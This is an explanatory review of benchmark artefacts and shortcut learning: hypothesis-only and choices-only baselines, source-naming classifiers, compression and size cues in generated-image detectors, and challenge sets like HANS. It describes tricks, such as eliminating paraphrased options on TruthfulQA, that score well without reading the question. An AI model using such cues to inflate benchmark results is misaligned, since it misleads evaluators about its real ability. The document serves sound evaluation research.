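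The top words show more of the workers' habits. In true sentences, workers replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least" and dropped mentions of gender. Neutral sentences also contain superlatives such as "favorite", and contradictions contain "no" and "never" or describe clothed people as naked. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, the true hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock, the neutral one is that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for them.

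None of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI appears in more than 3.2% of the contradictions, so the classifier succeeded by picking up many small habits in the crowdworkers' writing.

Sentence length was another clue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least twelve words are neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailments. Workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect this overlap because it isn't given the premise.

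Gururangan and colleagues then called the test examples that fastText had labelled correctly "easy" and the rest "hard". They tested three strong systems of the time, all trained on both sentences. The best scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On matched MultiNLI, it scored 77.0% overall and 64.1% on the hard examples. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on artefacts.

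The system must often have used the premise, because one that merely reproduced fastText's answers would have scored zero on the hard examples. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that diagnose why AI agents fail, recommends reporting both what the full system gains over the partial-input classifier and what it loses. On SNLI, the system corrected fastText's mistakes on about 24% of the test set and made new mistakes on about 4%. Its lower score on hard examples is consistent with some reliance on the cue, but hypotheses whose wording gives no hint of the label may also be harder for other reasons.

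Keeping only the hard examples would not guarantee a clean dataset. If someone deleted every contradiction that contained "no", the remaining hypotheses with that word would all be entailed or neutral, so "no" would indicate that the label is not contradiction.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network on ten datasets, showing it only the hypotheses. It clearly beat always guessing the most frequent label on six of them. It gained 35 points over that baseline on SNLI and about 20 on MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses workers had written. On the five datasets where workers had only judged ready-made pairs, it gained 5 to 7 points on two and nothing on the other three. This fits the idea that artefacts enter when people write to fit a label. But Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend across construction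 methods, partly because of the three datasets that programs had converted from other language tasks.

One of the converted datasets contains hypotheses such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing". The classifier scored 86.6% on it, more than the best published system that used both sentences. Ordinary knowledge may explain part of this score, since people usually are aware of what they do. Another dataset was made by replacing words in a sentence, which sometimes left a false hypothesis ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations", so a classifier could get the label from the grammar alone.

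The cues in hypotheses written by language models seem to carry over from one model to another. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI.

The method is older than these studies. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces it through visual question answering (answering questions about pictures). VQA, an early benchmark for the task, came with scores for models given only the question. On another benchmark, Visual7W, models given only the question and the candidate answers were competitive with models that also had the picture.

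### The answers without the question

A multiple-choice benchmark has the same weakness if the right answers differ consistently from the wrong ones. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer falsely because of a popular misconception, acquired such a difference when its answers were reused for multiple choice. Lin, Chua and Evans (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, explain that they had designed the benchmark for open-ended answers. Many of the reference answers were paraphrases of one another, so that graders could recognise the same claim in different words. The multiple-choice version combined one correct answer with four or five incorrect ones, and it became common to show a model the whole list at once.

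Paraphrases among the options in a multiple-choice question help a test-taker who knows nothing about the subject. If one option is that a song is about smoking weed and another is that it is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only correct answer, so the test-taker can rule out both. Another trick is to choose the option least like the others. Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that a test-taker using both tricks could score 79.6% without seeing the question. When they had a language model apply the tricks, it scored about two thirds, compared with 22.4% for random guessing.

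Lin, Chua and Evans responded with a version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer, which removes both tricks. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that the answers in the new version still differ in style. They described each answer by six features:

- the number of negation words
- whether it opens with a negation
- the rate of hedging words such as "probably"
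- its length in words
- the average length of the words
- the variety of the words

They then trained a logistic regression, which adds up the features with learned weights, to label each answer on its own as true or false. They split the 790 pairs for training and testing, always keeping both answers in a pair together. The classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and its AUROC was 0.715.

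Most of the signal came from negation. About a quarter of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. "No" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and none of the false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592.

This is not obviously an artefact. The questions concern misconceptions, so the true answer is often that nothing happens or that no such thing exists, and Namjoo and colleagues accept that a negative answer is often appropriate. The association may well persist among questions about popular myths. But it would mislead a developer who used the answers to train a general detector of false statements, because ordinary true statements aren't especially likely to begin with "no".

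One small test suggests that the features only weakly predict the true answer in other data. Namjoo and colleagues applied the classifier to 131 new pairs on neutral factual subjects, and it chose the true answer in 59.5% of them, compared with 50% expected by chance. With so few pairs, the measured score would typically be off by about four points. A language model wrote the pairs, so they may have stylistic patterns of their own.

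Namjoo and colleagues ran the same six-feature audit on 13 other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Detecting invented answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Detecting invented medical answers | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA (two-choice) | Truthfulness | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Natural language inference | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Natural language inference | 0.591 |
| MultiRC | Multiple choice | 0.588 |
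| SelfCheckGPT | Detecting invented statements | 0.580 |
| FEVER | Fact verification | 0.578 |
| ANLI | Natural language inference | 0.559 |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 0.550 |
| OpenBookQA | Multiple choice | 0.542 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 0.509 |
| RTE | Natural language inference | 0.500 |

They rank the benchmarks by AUROC because accuracy can mislead when the labels are unbalanced. The classifier was 75% accurate on OpenBookQA, for example, but three in four answers in that benchmark are wrong, so labelling every answer wrong would be just as accurate.

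False answers in HaluEval QA average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for true ones. Removing the features that reflect length and regularity lowers the AUROC from 0.973 to 0.544. The same artefact is present in a second benchmark, HaluBench, because 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples come unchanged from HaluEval QA. The AUROC on those examples is 0.971. In MedHallu, where a language model wrote the false answers, length is only part of the difference between true and false answers, since word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.710.

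BoolQ, PIQA and RTE come closest to passing. The scores for BoolQ and PIQA are slightly above what chance would normally produce, but too low to help a model much. RTE shows no detectable signal, though with only 277 texts the plausible range runs from 0.435 to 0.571. These results concern six features that the researchers chose with TruthfulQA in mind. SNLI scores only 0.591 on them, yet a classifier given the words of its hypotheses can label two thirds of them correctly. A benchmark could therefore pass this audit and still contain strong artefacts in its vocabulary.

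In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a much more capable classifier, the four-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the choices alone. If a benchmark had no training set, they trained on half of the test set and tested on the other half. The model scored 83% on the two-choice TruthfulQA. On MMLU, a broad collection of four-choice exam questions, it scored 39%, where guessing would give 25%.

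The model scored further above chance on benchmarks whose wrong answers came from language models. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU to ten choices, with additional wrong answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Guessing would give 10% on it, and the model scored 41%. On an imitation of MMLU in which a language model had written both the questions and the answers, it scored 61%. It scored 34% on SuperGPQA, which also has ten choices and which its makers wrote with a language model's help. These comparisons suggest that machine-written wrong answers add cues, though the benchmarks differ in other ways too.

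Some cues are easy to see once someone points them out. In one MMLU-Pro question about the entropy of a gas, the correct answer is "0", and the other nine choices all have the unit J/K. In a biology question, the correct choice is a much longer list than any other.

### Knowledge and learnable patterns

A language model that receives only the choices can also use facts from its training data. For example, it can pick "the watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system" over "you grow watermelons in your stomach" without seeing the question. The 83% on TruthfulQA therefore reflects both factual knowledge and patterns in the answers. A regression on six stylistic features doesn't use such facts, so its 68.9% is easier to interpret.

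One way to separate the two is to test the same language model before and after it trains on the benchmark. Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with only the choices, so training added 18 points. They also tested GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers had selected partly because models did worse on it when prompted with only the choices. After training, the classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag, higher than on the original HellaSwag, which shows that a check that relies on prompting can miss patterns that a model could learn.

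Brown and colleagues apply this comparison to benchmarks about images and video. They divide a test set into five parts, train a language model on only the text of four, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until they have scored every question, then subtract the same model's score from before this training. The difference is the part of the score that comes from learning the benchmark's own patterns, or at least those this model could find.

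The score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench, which covers spatial reasoning about videos of rooms, and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench, which tests visual skills such as judging depth. Both benchmarks generate questions by filling templates with objects and measurements, and the answers are very uneven. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the answer in 60 of the 64 that include them, and a bookcase is the answer in none of the 42 that include one. Some VSI-Bench questions share a scene, but the gain fell only from 17.9 points to 17.0 when Brown and colleagues kept each scene's questions in the same part.

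The result was different for MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with images. Training lowered the language model's score by 0.7 points when Brown and colleagues measured the probability it assigned to the right answer, and raised it by 5.4 points when they counted correct answers. GPT-4o, a larger model, still answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, which they attribute mainly to knowledge it already had. Such questions are a poor test of vision, but for a different reason, which rebalancing the answers would not fix.

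A pattern that a model can learn from a benchmark may also hold in the real world. Brown and colleagues count anything that makes the image unnecessary as a shortcut, whatever its origin. Dishwashers vary little in size, so a model can estimate the size of one in VSI-Bench without the video, and it could do the same in a real kitchen. That knowledge defeats the purpose of a vision test, but it isn't an artefact of how the test was built. A habit of answering "2" to counting questions would be much less likely to work outside the benchmark.

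A step's position can be a cue, as well as its content. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined benchmarks in which a model reads the record of an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and identifies the step where it went wrong. The study tested rules that use only a step's position on 14 sets of examples from five benchmarks. On τ-bench, replaying the attempts confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures, and the labels for the rest follow a convention. In sets of examples where such steps are rare, the label usually falls on the moment when the agent gave up, so a rule that picks the last step is nearly always right. Position was nearly useless when the study scored only the failures with a confirmed step.

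### When the test finds nothing

A dataset can pass a partial-input test and still contain an obvious artefact. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding code words to SNLI, one to each premise and one to each hypothesis. They used nine combinations of six code words, chosen so that each pair indicated the label but no single word did. For example, A with B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction and A with D meant neutral. A classifier given only one of the sentences can't use its code word to predict the label, but a classifier given both can predict every label from the code words alone.

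They also looked for such combinations in the real SNLI. A classifier based on BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 70.10% on the hypotheses alone. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, a net gain equal to 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one of these examples, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying and the added noun is "camera". The classifier correctly chose contradiction, apparently because the training data contains many children smiling at cameras.

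Feng and colleagues regard the added noun as useless to a human reader, so they attribute the whole improvement to artefacts. That seems too strict. In another of their examples, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. A reader could reasonably treat the noun as weak evidence for the hypothesis. Some of the 15% probably comes from legitimate evidence like this, although the code words are enough to show the general point.

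A test can also find nothing because the classifier is too weak to use the information in the visible part of the input. One of the datasets in Poliak and colleagues' survey contains hypotheses such as "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient", whose truth a reader can judge from the sentence alone. Their classifier scored 49.95% on it, no better than guessing. Chandak and colleagues repeated their choices-only test with DeBERTa, a smaller and older model, and it learned nothing on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-4B had reached 41%. A negative result is therefore evidence only about the part of the input and the kind of classifier tested.

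Benchmark makers sometimes run partial-input classifiers while building a dataset and reject the examples that the classifiers solve. Feng and colleagues give the example of SWAG, where the task is to choose how a situation continues. Its makers selected wrong answers that a group of such classifiers could not tell from the right ones, but BERT, given the full input, soon solved the benchmark easily. Feng and colleagues suspect that a dataset built this way may be just difficult enough that the classifiers used to build it fail.

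### Whether models use the cue

A successful test shows that a model could predict many of the labels from part of the input, but a model given the whole input may still use the rest. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person. A student whose exercises all lack the relevant context has to rely on whatever clues remain, but the same student might learn to do the task properly from the full exercises.

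They tested this with RoBERTa, a language model that scored 91% on SNLI with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone. They selected examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, then rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed but any artefact in the hypothesis still pointed to the old one. In one example, the original premise describes a girl in a green field with an ox, and the hypothesis is that she is riding her ox in a desert. They rewrote the premise to put her on the ox in the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment.

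The full-input model, RoBERTa, was clearly using the premise. It gave the new label on about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples. It was also right on about three quarters of 300 examples from a related task, in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The word-counting model also received the full input but scored only 16% and 24.3%.

The cues may still have had an effect, since the 73% is well below the model's usual 91%. When the edit turned a neutral example into an entailment, the model was right only 42% of the time, compared with at least 76% for every other change of label. Neutral hypotheses often contain an invented detail, and the model may have treated such details as a sign of neutrality even when the new premise confirmed them. With 50 examples for each change, the figures are imprecise, but this gap is too large to be an accident of sampling. Srikanth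 and Rudinger treat a successful partial-input test as a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, not as proof that it is. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later examined more tasks and found that whether models ignore the context depends on the task and the data.

Brown and colleagues have stronger evidence that a model learned the cues. They used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions about other scenes, then trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on them. Its score on the benchmark rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it. The model had evidently learned patterns in the questions and answers, although the two scores do not measure how much it relied on them when it had the video.

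Models that have not trained on a benchmark's data have less opportunity to learn its peculiarities. Turner and Kurzeja found that calling every HaluEval QA answer longer than 27 characters false would be right 93.3% of the time. GPT-3.5, which had to judge the answers from a prompt, scored 62.6%, so it was evidently not applying that rule. In the entropy question from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 J/K and picked the nearest option, 3.2 J/K, instead of the conspicuous "0". Other models may still use such cues, especially if they have trained on similar questions.

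To measure directly how much a model relies on a cue, a researcher has to change the cue without changing the correct answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* does this with the records of failed agents, moving one cue at a time while leaving the error in place. If the diagnosis changes, the moved cue must be the reason.

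## Audits of datasets whose classes were made in different ways

When the positive examples in a dataset come from one publisher, camera or program and the negative ones from another, an example's origin reveals its label. The two sources can differ in every part of an example, including its vocabulary, layout and file format, whereas a crowd worker's habit usually affects a few words.

If all the genuine articles in a corpus come from publisher A and all the fake ones from publisher B, a classifier that recognises A's style will label every article the same way as one that checks every fact perfectly. Only false articles from A or true ones from B can distinguish the two classifiers. Without such articles in the training data, simplicity bias favours the style classifier, because style is far easier to learn than fact-checking.

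An auditor looks for such differences in the dataset itself by reading the metadata, counting duplicates, comparing file formats and training simple classifiers on information that ought to be irrelevant.

### A fake-news corpus with one genuine source

Verma audited ISOT, a fake-news corpus whose genuine articles all come from Reuters, by removing one giveaway after another. The most obvious is a field that records each article's subject. Its value is "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for genuine articles and one of six others, such as "left-news", for fake ones. A classifier that received only this field reached an F1 of 1.000.

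The other two giveaways, the duplicate articles and the Reuters tag, mattered much less. Deleting the duplicates lowered the F1 of a logistic regression given only titles and bodies by 0.70 points, deleting the tag lowered it by 0.49, and deleting both lowered it by 1.21, to 0.9814. Shuffling the labels reduced the AUROC to 0.497, so a fault in the code is unlikely to explain the high scores.

The remaining signal was spread over thousands of words, so no list of banned words would have cleaned the corpus. The strongest signs of a genuine article included "said", "factbox" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of newswire reports. Those of a fake one included "video", "featured" and "getty", which come from the way websites present and credit pictures. Deleting the 100 strongest words left an F1 of 0.960, and deleting the 1,000 strongest left 0.926. Titles alone gave 0.927. A classifier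 trained on only 543 articles, 2% of the training set, reached 0.933.

Testing on articles published after the training articles, a common way to make a test more realistic, barely changed the results, presumably because the publishers kept their house styles. Testing on new subjects lowered scores more. Verma trained on Reuters political news and three of the fake articles' subjects, then tested on Reuters world news and the other three. As mentioned earlier, the best linear classifier's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81 in this test and recovered to 0.94 once Verma restored the original proportion of fake articles.

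The proportion of fake articles had dropped from 46.1% to 11.9%, but this did little harm by itself. If the classifier's error rates had stayed the same, F1 would have been about 0.97. The classifier also wrongly flagged about 5.5% of genuine articles in the new test, compared with 0.6% in the original. This higher false-alarm rate, combined with the much larger share of genuine articles, meant that 30% of the articles it flagged were genuine, which caused the large drop in F1.

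A more powerful model did worse on the new subjects. Verma trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on the same articles. Its F1 on the original test was 0.9993, higher than the linear classifier's. On the new subjects, its average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above genuine ones, fell by 12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the linear classifier. It was below the linear classifier's in all five training runs. At its normal cut-off, DistilBERT classified about 77% of the genuine world-news articles as fake, and its F1 was 0.26. Its validation score was still 0.9995 because the validation articles came from the training subjects.

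Verma's explanation is that no publisher in the corpus has both true and false articles, so a more capable model can't learn the intended rule from it. The model can only fit the publishers' styles more closely, which can make it do worse on other articles. This is plausible, but DistilBERT also received punctuation and digits, which the linear classifier did not. Verma considers this an advantage that can't explain the worse result, yet punctuation is part of a publisher's house style and may have offered further shortcuts. The comparison also covers only one small language model with standard settings.

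The linear classifier still had an AUROC of 0.987 on the new subjects. This is weak evidence that it can judge truth, because every genuine article still came from Reuters. The test on LIAR's political claims removed that link, and every model then ranked claims little better than chance. All of them were also less accurate than always answering "real", which is right 56.4% of the time.

### Asking a classifier to name the source

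An auditor who doesn't know which artefacts to look for can train a classifier to predict which dataset or source an example came from. If it does better than chance, the sources differ in some way that a model can learn. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced this check in 2011 as "Name That Dataset". Their classifier identified which of 12 datasets an image came from with 39% accuracy, compared with 8% for guessing, according to *Name that manufacturer* (2020).

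Larger and more varied collections have not made it harder to tell which dataset an image came from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to distinguish images from three huge web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. It identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. A very small network, with only 7,000 parameters, still reached 72.4%. As a control, Liu and He randomly split a single collection into pretend datasets. A network could then succeed only by memorising individual images, which became impractical as the number of images grew.

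*What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) traces most of the success of Liu and He's classifier to image size. The collections store images at different sizes, and researchers usually resize them all to 224 by 224 pixels before training. Shrinking a large photograph and enlarging a small one leave different fine textures, so the classifier can still partly infer the original size. Liu and He thought that it had learned something about what the images show, partly because its internal features were also useful for recognising objects.

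To test this, Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks that named the collection correctly for 84 to 87% of images. They then gave the networks computer-made textures that depicted no objects or scenes. When the textures started at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks attributed 75 to 83% of them to DataComp. When they started at 640 by 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, the networks attributed about half to CC. The researchers also trained networks on photographs shrunk to 112 pixels across and then enlarged to 224, which makes the resizing traces more alike. Accuracy fell to 68–72%, although this step also destroys real detail.

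Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure differences in content alone. They used DINOv2, a network that describes images mainly by what they show, to sort the photographs into three groups without using the dataset names. Even when the groups were matched to the collections as well as possible, only 47% of the photographs were in the right group. They conclude that the collections differ little in content. The result doesn't quite support this, because automatic grouping follows the largest differences between images, such as those between portraits and landscapes, and the collections could differ consistently in smaller ways. A simple classifier that learned the dataset names from the same DINOv2 descriptions reached 66.9% accuracy, which could come partly from content and partly from traces of size in the descriptions.

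In medicine, the people in each dataset can also differ. *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets* (2020) reports that a classifier given brain measurements from scans could identify which of 17 datasets a scan came from with over 70% accuracy. Using age and sex alone gave 37.9% accuracy, and chance was below 8%. The datasets therefore differed partly in who had been scanned, and the remaining differences may include those between scanners.

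Identifying an example's source is a problem only when the source helps predict the label. The source doesn't help if every source supplies each label in the same proportion, but in the fake-news corpus it completely determines the label.

### Compression and size in detectors of generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images are especially vulnerable to this fault because, unlike a model that recognises cows, they have to look for faint traces in the pixels, and compression and resizing leave similar traces. Real photographs in a dataset are often JPEG files, which discard fine detail to save space, while generated images are often PNG files, which discard nothing.

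In 2024, Patrick Grommelt and colleagues examined GenImage, a large collection of real and generated images. According to *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026), they found that detectors trained on the collection learned to separate real images from generated ones by format and size. Compressing the generated images as well as the real ones could make the detectors more reliable.

Ricker and colleagues reproduced the fault deliberately. They trained three detectors on the same 800 photographs and 800 matching generated images. One received both classes at random levels of compression, another received compressed photographs and uncompressed generated images, and the last received the reverse. The researchers then measured how much compressing a test image $x$ changed the detector's score:

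$$\Delta(x)=C(T(x))-C(x).$$

Here $C(x)$ is the probability, according to the detector, that the image is generated, and $T(x)$ is the compressed version. They averaged this change over many images and levels of compression:

| Detector's training data | Average change for photographs | Average change for generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes compressed at random | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only photographs compressed | −0.49 | −0.57 |
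| Only generated images compressed | +0.62 | +0.25 |

Compressing either kind of image pushed the detectors' predictions towards whichever class had been compressed in training. Accuracy alone can hide this, because the second and third detectors have similar accuracy when a tester compresses both classes equally, even though they make opposite mistakes.

Ricker and colleagues then applied the measure to six published detectors, using enlargement, shrinking, rotation, conversion to greyscale and two kinds of compression. Every detector was biased on at least one of these changes. Heavier JPEG compression consistently moved the scores of two detectors, AIDE and SPAI, towards "real". On one pair of datasets, AIDE's average accuracy rose under compression, so it would have done well in a conventional robustness test. The detector B-Free, which was trained on closely matched real and generated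 images, was stable under light and moderate JPEG compression on the main test images.

A shift in a published detector's scores isn't enough to identify its cause. Compression can also erase the traces that a generator leaves. Even with perfectly balanced training data, the scores of generated images would then move towards "real", while those of photographs, already close to zero, would stay the same. The deliberately biased detectors are clearer evidence because the researchers knew exactly what differed in training.

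Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Fusion Under Component Failure* that they found a severe imbalance in their test set only after a reviewer asked about it. They had tested detectors on 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 faces made by StyleGAN, a 2019 image generator. All were JPEG files with the same dimensions. A JPEG file's header contains a table that states how coarsely the file rounds off detail. In the 250 images per class that they checked, all the photographs had the same table and all the generated faces had a different one, so the header alone was enough to tell the two classes apart.

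The best detector, a version of AIDE, had an AUROC of 0.996 on the faces but 0.456 on a second set of 80 screenshots, with a plausible range of 0.33 to 0.59. Taking a screenshot rescales and recompresses an image whatever its class, so the detector may have lost a compression cue. It may also simply have failed on unfamiliar images and generators. The detector had not trained on these faces, so the cue could help only if it had already learned to associate heavier compression with real photographs. This is plausible because Ricker and colleagues found that association in another version of AIDE. Singh and colleagues did not test for it by saving both classes of faces in the same way and scoring them again.

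In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested detectors that take a score from an existing model without any training on labelled examples. They used 800 photographs and 700 generated images from GenImage. One score measures how closely an image resembles a copy that an autoencoder has rebuilt from a compressed description, since generated images tend to be reproduced more closely. In one version of this detector, heavy JPEG compression seemed to help, raising the AUROC from 0.740 to 0.762. When Zhou and Wang first saved every image as a high-quality JPEG, the apparent gain from heavier compression fell from 0.022 to 0.011, and almost all of the remaining gain came from images made by one generator, BigGAN.

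Saving both classes in the same way changed each detector's AUROC by at most 0.010 on images without the heavier compression. The detectors had little chance to learn the dataset's format difference because they had not trained on GenImage. The difference mainly distorted the conclusion about robustness. The correction was incomplete, since a photograph that was already a JPEG keeps some marks of its earlier compression when saved again.

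Size affected the results more. With another version of the same detector, Zhou and Wang got an AUROC of 0.911 on BigGAN images when they resized all images to a common size and 0.528 when they kept the original resolution. On Midjourney images, keeping the original resolution raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.989. A ranking of generators by ease of detection would therefore depend heavily on whether the images were resized.

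Some newer training sets avoid these mismatches by making each generated image from a real one, often by passing a photograph through an autoencoder, so that the two versions share their content, size and format. But Li, Yang and colleagues found that using a single rebuilding method leaves its own artefact (*Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, 2026). A detector trained on images from an autoencoder did better on images from diffusion models, the type behind most current image generators, while one trained on images from a different restoration method did better on images from an older type of generator. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu saved every image through the same JPEG procedure, but detectors still relied largely on a trace that the generator had left across the whole image (*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, 2026).

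### Manufactured "not enough information" examples

Dataset makers can also take two classes from real documents and manufacture the third. A fact-checking model, for example, classifies evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or providing too little information to decide. Dataset makers can collect passages that support or refute a claim, but they have to choose what counts as insufficient evidence. They may leave the evidence field empty, insert an unrelated passage or search for one that resembles the claim without supporting or refuting it.

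Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, used the SciFact set of scientific claims to test how the way a class is made affects what models learn. They kept the supported and refuted examples comparable and varied how they made the third class, "not enough information". Models trained with a fixed "no evidence" placeholder had an F1 of 1.000 for that class when the test used the placeholder too. When the test used related but insufficient passages, F1 was 0.000, because the models never answered that there was not enough information. This happened with three language models in all five training runs of each.

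Qiu and colleagues included the placeholder as an extreme case because it is so easy to learn. Unrelated passages are a subtler shortcut. A model trained on them can learn to answer "not enough information" whenever the topics differ, without judging whether the evidence is sufficient. Qiu and colleagues tested this on 54 difficult examples that people had confirmed as insufficient. The model labelled 21.6% of them correctly and 57.4% as supported. Training on passages that closely resembled the claim raised the share labelled correctly to 69.1%, and training on a mixture of five kinds of insufficient evidence raised it to 91.5%.

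Training on the wrong kind of example can also remove an ability that a model already has. Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, recognised 96.3% of the difficult examples before any training on this task, but 1.1% after training with placeholders only. Part of its initial success came from choosing "not enough information" too often, since it gave that answer in 45% of test cases and the answer was correct in 34%. The researchers changed only the manufactured class and held the rest of the training fixed, so this is stronger evidence than showing that a cue was available.

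More realistic examples can be mislabelled. Human checkers rejected 10.8% of 250 candidate examples of difficult insufficient evidence, including some in which the passage did support or refute the claim. There are also only 54 test examples, all about scientific claims. Qiu and colleagues found the same collapse after placeholder training on two Wikipedia datasets, but did not repeat the rest of the study on them.

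### Cancers from outside datasets

Mixing sources can create this fault in a dataset that did not have it. Breast-screening programmes see few cancers, so developers may want to add some from elsewhere. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) started with 5,997 exams from the screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, of which 149 were suspicious. They added abnormal cases from a collection of scanned film mammograms and from a Chinese collection of digital ones. Every normal exam came from Newfoundland and Labrador, so every exam from elsewhere was labelled abnormal.

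They kept an existing mammography network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output. Trained on local data alone, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.737 on local test images. Adding the Chinese cases lowered this to 0.644, adding the film cases to 0.640, and adding both to 0.620. At a fixed cut-off, the share of suspicious images that the classifier caught fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%, and false alarms did not fall. All three drops in AUROC were statistically significant, though the test treated up to four images from the same exam as independent, which overstates the certainty.

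To find out why, Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues trained another classifier on the same network's output to identify the source of each exam. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.9998, although every image had been processed identically. They infer that the cancer classifier had learned to detect an image's source instead of disease.

Their own results on mixed test sets are hard to reconcile with that. These sets included outside cases among the abnormal exams, while the normal exams were all local. If outside cases made up much of the abnormal group, a classifier that treated outside origin as a sign of cancer should have done very well, but the AUROC was only about 0.65.

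Other explanations fit at least as well. Each training batch of 80 images contained 20 abnormal ones, regardless of how many were available. The local training set had only about a hundred suspicious exams, so the much more numerous outside cases probably filled most of those 20 places, and the classifier saw far fewer local examples. The outside cases were also mostly clear, biopsy-confirmed abnormalities, while abnormalities in a screening programme are often subtle. The source-naming result shows that the cancer classifier could have used an image's source, but not that it did. Adding normal exams from the same outside sources would have broken the link between source and label, but neither outside collection contains any.

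## Experiments that change the cue and watch the model

Changing a cue while keeping the correct answer the same shows directly whether a model relies on the cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* did this with the records of failed agents. Comparing examples that happen to have the cue with examples that don't gives weaker evidence, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For instance, *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models were usually better at inferences from metaphors when the premise and hypothesis shared more of their wording. The overlap may have helped the models, but the harder pairs also tended to be longer, and a paraphrase can be difficult for reasons unrelated to overlap.

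An experiment can also keep the cue and change the correct answer. Srikanth and Rudinger did this by rewriting premises, so a model that relied on the cue would give the same answer as before.

### A challenge set for word overlap

A challenge set consists of test examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced one called HANS to test whether models trained on MultiNLI answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In the training data, this rule is right in 2,158 cases and wrong in 261. In about half of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut and still keep the first.

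HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but just half follow from their premises. "The doctor was paid by the actor", for example, does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". McCoy and colleagues tested four models that did well on MultiNLI's own test set, including BERT. All four answered "entailment" to nearly everything, so they were almost perfect on the half where that was correct and mostly below 10% on the other half, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got every pair wrong when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

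The sentences are somewhat hard for people too. Mechanical Turk workers labelled 76% of a sample correctly, and three linguists labelled 97% correctly. But the workers did about equally well on both halves, so they were not following the overlap rule. An inability to process grammar is also unlikely to explain the models' failure, since other tests had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data, and adding examples that break the rule raised the scores sharply.

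In every HANS pair, all the words in the hypothesis also appear in the premise, so the set does not test what happens when overlap changes. A model that answered "entailment" to any stilted, unfamiliar sentence would get the same scores as one that relied on overlap.

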